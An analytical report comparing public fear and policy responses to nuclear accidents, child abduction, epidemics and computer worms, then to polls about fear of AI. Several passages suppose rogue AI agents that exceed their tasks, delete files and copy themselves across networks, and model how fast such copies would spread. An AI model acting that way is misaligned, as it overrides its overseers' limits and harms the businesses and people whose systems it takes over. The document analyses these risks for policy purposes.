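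The actual chance was probably much lower. Jarvis and colleagues cite one study's estimate that another accident on that scale has a 50% chance of happening somewhere in the world within 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors. If they were about as safe as average, the chance of such an accident in Germany over 21 years was between 0.4% and 1%, at most a tenth of the chance needed to justify the closures.

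The next accident might be far worse than Fukushima, where the wind blew most of the radiation out to sea. With a 1% chance of an accident and the lowest estimate of what the closures cost, they would break even if the accident cost €6.3 trillion, about two years of Germany's output. A disaster upwind of a large city could conceivably cost that much, but the calculation also assumes the most pessimistic odds and the cheapest closures. A government that feared such a disaster could have closed only the reactors nearest to cities.

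So Germany over-responded even given what people knew in 2011, because doctors already knew that coal smoke killed people. Yet in a 2015 survey, more than 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues suspect that people react differently to nuclear power and coal because a nuclear accident can be traced to a particular plant, while even a doctor can't trace a patient's heart disease to a particular power station.

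The four companies that owned the reactors objected, but they also owned coal and gas plants, which earned more once the reactors closed. A tax on nuclear fuel would also have taken much of the profit from running the reactors for longer. This helps explain why a powerful industry did not stop the measure.

### Japan's evacuation and its winter electricity bills

Japan had better reasons to close its reactors, at least for a while. Its regulator had just failed, and nobody knew which other plants a tsunami could flood. But inspections and lawsuits dragged on, and the country ran no reactors for nearly two years from September 2013.

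Utilities burned imported gas, coal and oil instead, and raised their prices by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compares electricity use and deaths across these regions, which otherwise had much in common. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates that the higher prices caused 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country reacted in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

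That extrapolation is rough, because rural homes and winters differ from those in big cities. The figure also excludes deaths from extra air pollution. Prices rose because the reactors stayed closed, but the government could still have protected people by paying part of poor and elderly households' heating bills. Some of these deaths therefore resulted from a failure to guard against the side effects of closing the reactors, which was itself a precaution.

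The evacuation was more immediately deadly. The government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave and told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* (Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after being moved and 17 more died within three months. Nobody had planned for a release that large, so staff had to move bedridden patients in a hurry, without enough suitable transport. By comparison, Japan's government has attributed one death, of a plant worker with lung cancer, to radiation from the accident.

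The total toll is uncertain. By the end of 2025, local governments had certified 3,810 deaths as indirectly caused by the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident together, according to Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026). More than 2,300 of them were in Fukushima Prefecture, where the evacuation lasted longest. The authorities count a death only if the family applies for condolence money, so the official count misses deaths in families that don't apply. *Examining the Indirect Death Surveillance System of The Great East Japan Earthquake* compared total deaths with the expected number and estimated 4,657 indirect deaths in the three worst-hit prefectures, when the official count was 3,784. But committees sometimes certify deaths without a medical assessment, so the official count may also include people who would have died anyway.

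Matsumoto and colleagues say that an "excessive response" to the nuclear accident led to many of these deaths. This criticism is fair for the frailest patients but not for everyone. In their simulations of large releases, people within 30 kilometres could receive more than 100 millisieverts in a week, the level at which the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends protective measures. In March 2011 officials didn't know how much worse the release would get, so moving healthy families out for a few weeks was reasonable.

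Staying indoors could have given hospitals time. In the same simulations, two days inside cut the dose over a week by 40% to 60%, depending on which radioactive substances escaped. Evacuating a bedridden patient was then justified only if avoiding the remaining dose was worth the danger of the move. But sheltering failed because nobody had stocked the hospitals for it. Those in the zone where people were supposed to stay inside soon ran short of staff and supplies, and some then had to evacuate in an emergency.

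About 160,000 people had left their homes by May 2012, and 22,625 were still living elsewhere on May 1, 2026, according to Fukushima Prefecture's *Transition of the number of evacuees* (2026). Some had left voluntarily from outside the evacuation zones.

### Reactors that come back

Fear of nuclear power fades slowly, and it seems to fade fastest when electricity is scarce. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. In 2025, Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law, and Japan's government dropped its promise to depend on nuclear power as little as possible.

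The United States is trying to revive three closed nuclear plants to meet rising electricity demand, partly from data centres. No commercial reactor is known to have produced electricity again after decommissioning began (The Review, 2026, *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*). One of the three is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which could reopen in 2027 and sell its power to Microsoft. Another, Palisades in Michigan, closed in 2022. At the end of October, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said it would restart before the end of the year, though critics question its safety (Combs, 2026, *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year*). *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (Larson, 2026) presents the restarts as an example of how fast regulators can move.

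None of these three plants closed because of a scare, so they are weak evidence that people have forgotten Three Mile Island. They show that a government will accept a feared technology again once it badly wants what the technology produces. Reactors that closed because of fear have been harder to reopen. Germany shut its last three in April 2023, and their owners have been dismantling them. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. Three months later, most voters in a referendum supported restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

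A short pause in AI training would be much easier to undo. The chips and the data would still be there, and a company could resume within days. But after a ten-year pause, the chips would be obsolete and the engineers would have other jobs.

### Kidnappings by strangers

Fear of child abduction has depended even less on the number of victims. In the early 1980s, after several famous cases, American campaigners and politicians often said that strangers abducted as many as 50,000 children a year. The fear grew through a typical availability cascade, with photographs of missing children printed on milk cartons. The *Denver Post* won a Pulitzer Prize for showing that most missing children had run away or were with a parent in a custody dispute.

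The US Justice Department later paid for national surveys to find the true number. Researchers call the crime that parents imagine a "stereotypical kidnapping". A stranger or slight acquaintance takes a child and keeps them overnight, carries them at least 50 miles, demands a ransom, intends to keep them for good, or kills them. *Nonfamily Abducted Children* (Finkelhor, Hammer and Sedlak, 2002) estimated 115 of these kidnappings in a year. *Child Victims of Stereotypical Kidnappings Known to Law Enforcement in 2011* (Wolak, Finkelhor and Sedlak, 2016) estimated 105. In the later survey, 92% of the children came home alive, up from 57% in the earlier one.

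Under a broader legal definition, the earlier survey found about 58,200 abductions in a year. This definition covers any case in which someone outside the family uses force or threats to move a child, or to hold one for an hour in an isolated place. Many of the people responsible were friends, neighbours or other acquaintances. These crimes can be terrible, but they are 500 times as common as the ones on the news. A campaigner who quotes the large number while telling the story of a rare case misleads people without saying anything false. "Rogue agent incident" could become a similar category, counting an agent that deletes a folder together with one that copies itself around the world.

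The United States had about 74 million children in 2011, so each had about a one in 700,000 chance of a stereotypical kidnapping that year. Roughly eight of the victims died. In the same year, more than 1,100 children under 15 died in traffic accidents, and abuse or neglect, mostly by parents, killed around 1,500. Yet in a 2022 Pew survey, 28% of American parents were extremely or very worried that someone might kidnap their child.

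Perhaps there are so few kidnappings because parents are careful. The surveys can't rule this out, though the number of kidnappings hardly changed from one survey to the next. It also isn't irrational for parents to fear a very unlikely event that would be unbearable, but most of the same parents drive, even though a death in a car is just as final.

### Alerts and registries

American laws on child abduction are named after children who were victims. In 1989 a stranger abducted 11-year-old Jacob Wetterling in Minnesota, and a 1994 federal law named after him required states to keep registries of sex offenders. That year a convicted sex offender killed seven-year-old Megan Kanka in New Jersey, and in 1996 Megan's Law required states to tell the public where such offenders lived. The 1996 murder of nine-year-old Amber Hagerman in Texas led to AMBER alerts, which police send to broadcasters,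 road signs and mobile phones when they believe that an abducted child is in serious danger. The alerts describe the child, the suspect and the car.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children credits AMBER Alerts with the recovery of more than 1,200 children. The criminologist Timothy Griffin doubts that many of those children would otherwise have died. *Does AMBER Alert "Save Lives"?* (Griffin, Williams and colleagues, 2016) examined 448 alerts. More than a quarter helped someone find the child, but there was little evidence that the alerts routinely saved lives. The abductor was usually a parent or someone else the child knew, and similar cases ended safely without help from an alert. The most dangerous abductors act too fast for an alert to stop them. In a study by the Washington state attorney general's office, about three quarters of the abducted children who were murdered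 died within three hours, and police often need that long to learn of an abduction and issue an alert.

Griffin can't observe what an abductor would have done without the alert, and some parents in custody disputes do kill their children. An alert also takes little time. If a million people each spend five seconds on one, the total is about 1,400 hours, which many people would give for even a small chance of saving a child. Griffin and Miller call the system "crime control theater", a measure that appears to fight a crime without doing much about it. They may be right about its effect, but a measure that takes so little time isn't an over-response just because its effect is small. The system does harm if it leads legislators to think they have dealt with the problem.

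The registries have better evidence behind them, and it is stranger. Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, studied reported sex offences in 15 states that introduced their laws at different times. They separated two measures that politicians often treat as one:

- Registration gives the police an offender's name and address. It reduced reported sex offences by about 13% for a registry of average size. Nearly all of the reduction was in crimes against people the offender knew, such as relatives and neighbours. There was little sign of an effect on attacks by strangers, which were the reason for the laws.
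- Notification gives the same information to the public. It seems to have deterred people who were not yet on a registry, probably because they feared the shame. But it made registered offenders more likely to offend again. Prescott and Rockoff suggest that people who can't find a job, a home or friends have less to lose by committing another crime.

The second result is less certain than the first, because the crime reports don't record whether an offender was already on a registry. Prescott and Rockoff had to infer it from how the effect of notification changed with the registry's size. If they are right, a registry that only the police could see reduced crime, but public notification, which reassured voters, offset some of its own benefit by making registered offenders more likely to reoffend. There is a similar choice between confidential and public reporting of AI incidents. A company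 might report an agent's near misses to a regulator in confidence but hide them if each report would make the news.

Both laws were also aimed mainly at strangers, who committed about 7% of the sexual assaults on children that police recorded, according to Justice Department figures from 2000. Relatives and acquaintances committed the rest.

### Walking to school

The largest harm from fear of child abduction may be children's loss of independence, which does not appear in any budget. *U.S. School Travel, 2009* (McDonald, Brown and colleagues, 2011) found that 48% of American children aged five to 14 usually walked or cycled to school in 1969, but only 13% did in 2009. Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund (2023) argue that this loss of independence is an important cause of the long rise in anxiety and depression among young people.

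It is hard to say how much of this is due to fear of kidnapping. Schools also grew larger and moved further from people's homes, and traffic increased. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked parents in 2004 what kept their children from walking to school, 62% mentioned distance, 30% traffic and 12% crime. The evidence for a link to mental health is also mostly that the two trends moved together, and many other things changed in children's lives over the same decades.

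Still, even a small part of the change would be expensive. A parent who spent 100 hours a year escorting a child only because of kidnappers, and valued that time at $15 an hour, would be paying $1,500 to remove a risk of one in 700,000. That is about $1 billion for each kidnapping prevented, before counting anything the child loses. An escort also protects the child from traffic, so few parents are really paying that much to prevent kidnapping. But a parent who drives the child instead replaces a tiny risk with a larger one, as did the Americans who drove rather than flew in the autumn of 2001.

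Some states have started to correct this. In 2018 Utah changed its definition of neglect so that parents could let a sensible child walk to school or play outside alone, and several other states have passed similar laws. As with nuclear power, the correction took more than 30 years.

### Which one AI would resemble

People can easily give up a technology if they don't notice the difference. In 1979, Americans who lived near a nuclear plant couldn't tell its electricity from any other kind. When a utility cancelled a reactor and burned coal instead, customers still had power, their bills rose a little, and the people who died from the smoke never knew the cause. But many people already use AI in their daily lives, including many who worry about it. If a government switched off a popular model, its users would notice the same morning, and no other kind of software could replace it unnoticed.

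That makes a ban on the AI people already use unlikely, and a response like the one to child abduction more likely. Parents supported measures against strangers but didn't give up cars, schools or relatives, where most of the danger was. People who depend on an AI assistant may likewise demand alerts, public registers of dangerous models and laws named after victims, while still giving the assistant their passwords. The typical harmful agent so far has been one that a company deployed itself and gave too much access, so it is more like an acquaintance than a stranger.

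But some parts of the AI industry do resemble reactors. A data centre is large, belongs to a distant company, and sits near people who never asked for it. A person can oppose data centres and the training of new models and still use a chatbot, just as Germans could protest against reactors and still have electricity at home. If fear stops anything, it will probably be new data centres and training runs. The public will hardly notice the loss, because people don't miss medicines that a better model would have helped to discover.

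The leading developers might not resist a freeze very hard, either. They could still sell their existing models, as German utilities could still run their coal plants, and a freeze would hold back their competitors.

A mild, mostly symbolic response to child abduction was tolerable because the danger stayed small. Even with weak laws, strangers kidnapped about as many American children in 2011 as in the late 1990s. AI agents, however, are getting more capable every few months. If legislators respond to the first serious incident with only an alert system, the lack of stronger measures could be harmless at first but dangerous two years later.

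## Epidemics and computer worms

Writers choose terrorism, nuclear power and child abduction as examples because people overreacted to them, so these cases can't show how often fear leads to overreaction. Someone arguing that people underreact could choose asbestos, tobacco and leaded petrol, where warnings were ignored for decades. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* made a similar selection in 2001. In every case in its first volume, warnings existed but nobody acted on them in time. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

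In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner found 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later science showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In others, such as the scare over the MMR vaccine and autism, regulators had never restricted anything.

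The 88 cases are accusations of overreaction drawn from an unknown number of responses, so the 5% figure does not measure how often responses are excessive. The definition is also narrow, as a critic at Cambridge Network complained. It leaves out every excessive response to a real danger, so the security spending after September 11 would not count. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their evidence cannot support that, but it does suggest that people are too quick to allege overreaction.

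Epidemics and computer worms are the closest precedents for a rogue agent that copies itself, because pathogens and worms spread the same way. They include plenty of cases of both over-response and under-response, but they are not a fair sample either. A fair test would start with every serious warning from some period, chosen before anyone knew how it turned out.

### Ten days late

Suppose a rogue agent has made 100 copies of itself and the number doubles every two days. A team that starts ten days late has 3,200 copies to remove instead of 100, because the number has doubled five times.

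The delay can also make the cleanup impossible. A team that can clean 500 machines a day would clear the first 100 in a few hours. But 3,200 copies make more than 1,000 new ones a day, so the same team would fall further behind each day. Somebody would then have to stop the copying itself, perhaps by disconnecting networks, which would disrupt thousands of businesses with clean machines.

A response can therefore start too late and then become too severe. The severe measure may still do more good than harm by the time someone orders it, in which case the mistake was the earlier delay, but people who notice only the shutdown will call it panic.

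The same arithmetic can also lead people to over-respond. Extending the curve for two months gives more than 100 billion copies, several times the number of computers and phones in the world. Growth slows as epidemics run out of people to infect and worms run out of vulnerable machines. A large AI model needs powerful chips, so its copies might run out of suitable machines much sooner than a worm's would. Officials have to act while the numbers are small, using a forecast that will eventually be too high.

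### The epidemic that never came

In January 1976 a new strain of influenza, known as swine flu, made soldiers ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. It resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that blood tests suggested more than 200 soldiers had caught the new strain. David Sencer, then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, pushed hard for a vaccination programme.

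Experts had good reasons to expect an epidemic. New strains usually appeared at a low level late in one flu season and spread widely in the next. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Two popular theories about flu cycles also suggested that one was due. In March, President Gerald Ford's scientific advisers voted unanimously for vaccinating the whole country, and Ford asked Congress for $135 million to do it, saying it was better to "gamble on the side of caution".

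That was a sensible gamble given what people knew in March. The 1968 pandemic, the milder of the previous two, had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination would prevent half of a similar loss, the $135 million programme would break even at about a 7% chance of a pandemic (0.135 ÷ (0.5 × 3.9)). Even with the lawsuits over side effects, which raised the total cost to about $225 million, the break-even probability would have been under 12%.

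But a better option was to make the vaccine and wait to distribute it. One member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested this, but the committee never properly discussed it. By some accounts, Sencer and a few others talked it over during a break and decided that distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. They had a point, because in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the massive outbreaks began.

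The case for waiting grew stronger through the year. British researchers infected six volunteers with the strain, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. When vaccination started in the autumn, the strain had caused no known epidemic anywhere. The government went ahead and vaccinated about 40 million people. In December the CDC suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare condition that can cause paralysis. It affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

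The suspension itself did some harm, because the government also withheld flu vaccine from high-risk people, whom it had been vaccinating against another strain, A/Victoria, as well. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Swine Flu Affair*, the new health secretary had to decide in February 1977 whether to release the vaccine.

Making the vaccine was reasonable, but giving it to 40 million people when no epidemic had appeared was probably an over-response. Hansen and Tickner class the programme as a false alarm but say that even with hindsight it isn't obviously an overreaction, since the virus could have killed millions if it had returned.

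The alarm behind the vaccination programme was among experts, whose theories all happened to agree. Public fear played little part. Officials tried to keep news coverage calm, and four fifths of Americans were never vaccinated. Sencer said that officials reconsidered the programme three times, but they stopped it only after side effects appeared.

### A lost month and a long lockdown

Britain, by contrast, responded too slowly to COVID-19. Its public inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month". Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired none of the government's emergency meetings that month and that work slowed during a school holiday. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance and isolate if they were ill. A week later it ordered a lockdown.

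The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports the inquiry's conclusion that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England, roughly half the toll of the first wave. The inquiry also found that no lockdown might have been necessary if the government had introduced voluntary measures sooner. As in the doubling example, delay made the problem harder to contain. Infections were doubling about every three or four days, so waiting a week multiplied them by about four, and measures that would have been enough earlier no longer were.

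The figure of 23,000 comes from a model, and many people had already begun to stay at home before the order. Tests were also so scarce in early March that officials didn't know how far the virus had spread. But the case that Britain did too little doesn't depend on hindsight, because officials had seen what happened in Wuhan, and Italy had locked down the whole country by 10 March.

Whether governments later did too much is harder to settle, because estimates of what restrictions achieved differ widely. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra et al., 2020) calculated that restrictions prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May 2020. *Did Lockdowns Work?* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2023) combined the results of other studies and concluded that the spring 2020 lockdowns prevented only about 6,000 deaths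 in Europe, or around 3% of the total.

One estimate is 500 times the other mainly because the researchers made different comparisons. Flaxman and colleagues compared what happened in Europe with a scenario in which nobody changed their behaviour, so they counted everything frightened people did to protect themselves as an effect of government policy. Herby and colleagues compared strict rules with milder ones, and excluded studies based on epidemic models like Flaxman's. Their critics object that a few studies dominated the average.

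Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tried to separate the effect of lockdown orders from the effect of public fear. They used mobile phone data to compare visits to similar American businesses on either side of a boundary between areas with different rules. Visits fell by 60%, but the legal restrictions explained only 7 of those 60 percentage points. If that is right, lockdown orders prevented fewer deaths than their supporters believed and did less economic damage than their opponents believed, because many people were staying at home out of fear anyway.

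The case that governments over-responded to COVID is strongest for schools. Children were at low risk from the virus and lost a lot when schools closed, and many American schools stayed shut well into 2021. The British inquiry said lockdown left "lasting scars", especially on children, but also concluded that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 "undoubtedly saved lives", as NEN's *COVID verdict* reports. Both sides can cite Sweden, which kept schools open for children under 16. Its COVID death rate in 2020 was roughly ten times Norway's, but its excess deaths over the first three years of the pandemic were among the lowest in Europe.

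### Money that arrives afterwards

Governments tend to pay for epidemic preparedness just after an epidemic and then lose interest, much as Downs's attention cycle predicts. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government gave state and local health departments about $940 million a year to prepare for emergencies. By 2020 the grant had fallen to $675 million, before adjusting for inflation. The 2009 flu pandemic used up about 85 million protective masks from the national stockpile, and the government had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

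Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money during the Ebola epidemic of 2014. By early 2018 much of it was running out, and the CDC was preparing to scale back its work on preventing epidemics in 39 of 49 countries. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, but it did not lead to lasting funding either. In 2021 the White House proposed a $65 billion plan to prepare for the next pandemic, and Congress funded little of it. In 2025 the government cancelled almost $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that reached the public fastest in 2020.

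### Votes for relief

Perhaps politicians neglect preparedness because it wins them no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with data on storms, floods, fires and earthquakes in the United States. The data covered nearly all 3,141 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up disaster damage in the three years before each election, federal spending on relief, and federal spending on preparedness.

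Some counties always get more storms or always vote for one party, so Healy and Malhotra in effect compared each county with itself at other elections. They also controlled for national swings, the amount of damage, and how well the president's party had done in the county in the previous election.

When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness won no detectable votes, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. The gain came only from relief paid directly to individuals, not from money for clearing debris, which helps a whole town.

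Yet preparedness was a much better use of money than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7.37 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Their figures imply a wide range for the first estimate, roughly $1.60 to $13, but even the low end is more than the dollar spent. These are averages, so the next project might prevent less damage per dollar than the ones the government had already chosen. Still, the government was spending about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

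In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters are not so short-sighted. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. When the survey described hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other, spending on prevention won 3.3 times as much extra support as spending on relief. Voters also approved nine of 11 real referendums on disaster preparedness (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects.

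Both studies could be right. Everyone in the survey learned what the governor had spent, while few real voters hear that someone has strengthened a flood barrier. It is also easy to accept a tax rise in a survey, and 11 referendums are not many. Gilens and colleagues cite work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that state legislators wrongly believed voters cared more about relief than preparedness. A politician who believes that has little reason to advertise preparedness, and so never finds out that voters might like it.

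Doubt about whether preparedness works may also reduce support for it. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) asked people in a part of Malawi that floods almost every year to choose between imaginary candidates. Respondents gave more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts. But when they learned that the preparedness had worked, they valued it about as much as relief that had worked.

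Evidence from other real policies is mixed. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, reports that incumbents who promised money for rebuilding after the German floods of 2021 gained votes. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found that incumbents in California gained nothing overall when the state stopped insurers from dropping customers in areas exposed to wildfires. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez are more hopeful in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, but they studied a Mexico City programme that helped individual households cope with water shortages, a benefit people could see at home.

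A government preparing for rogue agents would have little of that kind to show anyone. Compensation for businesses that lost their files would probably win more votes than backups that saved the files, even though the backups would probably cost less.

### Five outbreaks on computers

A computer virus spreads through files or disks that people share, while a worm spreads across a network by itself. In the best-known outbreaks, the amount of alarm had little to do with the amount of damage.

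| Outbreak | Alarm and damage | Had people left a known fix unapplied? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Roughly in proportion: it disrupted about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet | Partly. Weak passwords were a familiar problem, but other flaws had no widely available fix |
| Michelangelo virus, 1992 | Alarm far exceeded damage: forecasts of up to 5 million infections, against a few thousand | Yes. Software could already remove it, but many people had none |
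| Conficker worm, 2008 | Alarm exceeded damage, though millions of machines were infected | Yes, for about a month |
| WannaCry worm, May 2017 | Damage exceeded earlier alarm: it hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries | Yes, for two months |
| NotPetya worm, June 2017 | Damage exceeded earlier alarm: about $10 billion | Yes, for three months, though the fix alone was not enough |

Of the five cases, the Morris worm is the closest to an agent that oversteps its task. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, apparently didn't mean to do any damage, but the worm copied itself far faster than he had intended and overloaded the machines it reached. A friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the overloaded network delayed them. Some organisations had disconnected themselves for safety, which cut them off from the people sending out repairs. Within weeks, the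 US Defense Department funded a small emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to future incidents. The team cost little, addressed what had gone wrong, and outlasted the scare by decades, so fear sometimes produces about the right response.

The Michelangelo virus was a false alarm promoted by antivirus vendors. It was due to erase data on 6 March 1992, the artist's birthday. John McAfee, who sold antivirus software, predicted between 50,000 and 5 million infections, according to a history of viruses from Stanford University, and the larger number made the headlines. A timeline archived at DiscMaster records that a manager at a competing company also gave a figure of 5 million. Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us* recounts that the forecast had shrunk to one million by 2 March. The virus spread to only a few thousand machines, according to the Computer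 History Museum's *What Happened on March 6th*, fewer than even McAfee's lowest figure.

The journalist George Smith, in *The Little Virus That Didn't*, calls the coverage "Chicken Little journalism". The warnings may have led some people to find and remove the virus in time, which could explain some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that millions of people quietly did so in a month. The response was mild, since most people only had to run a program that some companies gave away. Symantec's free program looked only for Michelangelo, so it would have left a nervous user exposed to all other viruses.

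Conficker gave people better reason to worry. It took over millions of Windows computers, which its controllers could have used together to attack almost any target. The infected machines regularly checked a long, changing list of web addresses for instructions. Security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group and blocked or registered the addresses before the worm's author could use them. News reports warned of chaos on 1 April 2009, when the worm was due to start using a much longer list, but very little happened.

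The working group considered this its greatest success, and not cleaning the infected machines its greatest failure, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) reported that millions were still infected two years later. Nobody knows whether the group prevented a disaster or the worm's author never planned one. Either way, the effort was small compared with the damage millions of hijacked computers could have done, so the alarm was more justified than the quiet ending suggests. But the owners of the infected machines did too little, since Microsoft had released a fix before the worm appeared.

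Neglected updates did much more harm in 2017. WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health trusts in England. Hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix in March, two months earlier, and the health service's technology agency had told trusts to install it. The outbreak slowed within hours because a researcher happened to register a web address that worked as an off switch.

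Plenty of machines were still unpatched when NotPetya used the same flaw a little over six weeks later, even though that first warning had been on the news everywhere and the fix was free and widely known. Russian military hackers had aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world. It could also steal passwords and use them to reach patched machines, so one unpatched computer could endanger a whole company. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild about 4,000 servers. It recovered a vital record of its network only because a power cut had taken an office in Ghana offline before the worm arrived.

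Organisations put off updates because an update can interrupt work or break old equipment, such as a hospital scanner. The disruption is easier to see than the benefit, as it is when closing a cloud region. The European Environment Agency noticed the same imbalance with radiation and asbestos. Fear did little to correct it in 2017, because most of the people reading about WannaCry did not decide when to update the servers.

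A worm keeps using the methods its author gave it, so one fix can block a method for every copy at once. A rogue agent might look for another way in, but ordinary updates would still slow its spread. If updates lengthened the doubling time from two days to four, a team that started ten days late would face about six times as many copies as at the start, instead of 32 times.

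## What polls show about fear of AI

People mostly start to fear an epidemic or a computer worm once an outbreak is under way. Fear of AI is already widespread, although no rogue agent is known to have killed anyone. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

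Polls showing that people think AI is dangerous don't establish that voters would support almost any measure against a rogue agent, though a politician might draw that conclusion. Someone can believe that AI is dangerous without feeling upset about it, feel upset without voting on it, and vote on it without being willing to lose a day's pay over it. Pollsters have measured belief thoroughly, emotion and voting fairly well, and willingness to pay hardly at all.

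### Belief in the danger

In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% of people were very concerned about human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned and 25% were not. Other September polls had similar results. Politico asked more than 2,000 adults about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance, 17% were almost certain, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

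This belief predates the agents. In May 2023, when the best-known AI systems did little more than write text, 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that AI could threaten civilisation.

The answers are a poor guide to how likely people think a catastrophe is. If 17% of adults really expected AI to wipe out humanity, many of them would presumably vote on little else. But only 1% of voters picked AI as their top issue from a list of 16 in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). Even if all those voters belonged to the 17%, more than nine in ten of the people who were almost certain would still have picked another issue. Many of the 17% probably meant only that AI will certainly be powerful enough to destroy humanity one day.

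Small differences in wording also change the results. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and 53% said more harm. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), only 39% said AI does more harm than good. Gallup asked about society in general and let people answer that AI does equal amounts of each, and 52% chose that answer.

Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose agents. People who worried equally about both had to pick one, so the 33% understates how many worry about agents. Still, politicians who follow the majority will start with measures against criminals and terrorists. Some of these, such as better network security, would also slow a rogue agent, but others, such as checking the identity of a model's customers, would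 do nothing about an agent that no customer controls. Strong fear of AI could therefore produce a response that does little about rogue agents.

Nearly all these polls are American, and Americans are unusually worried. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The median across the countries was 34%, and South Korea's figure was 16%. The seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg found that people generally prefer rules that put safety first, so people in less worried countries may still accept precautions. But an agent that copied itself abroad could reach countries whose voters are much less alarmed than Americans, and whose governments would have less political reason to respond quickly.

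### Worried people who use AI every day

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* is more informative about emotion because it reports how people said they felt. The researchers surveyed 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Half said they were worried about AI, and 30% said they were angry about it, up from 19% in late 2024.

Public anger at AI companies may matter more than worry about AI. In the experiment on nuclear waste and radon, outrage made people nearly indifferent to the size of a risk, and many Americans already have a target for outrage in AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. In a CBS News (2026) poll in May, 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought the companies were trying to give themselves more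 power. After a serious incident, an angry public might care more about punishing the developer than about finding the agent's remaining copies.

Many people who worry about AI still use it. In the Rutgers survey, 27% of adults used it every day, and 48% of those daily users were worried about it, almost the same share as in the whole population. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 13% of American adults use AI daily and worry about it.

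Their worry may still be sincere. One person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful without making a rogue agent any less likely. Some people also have little choice, since 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI.

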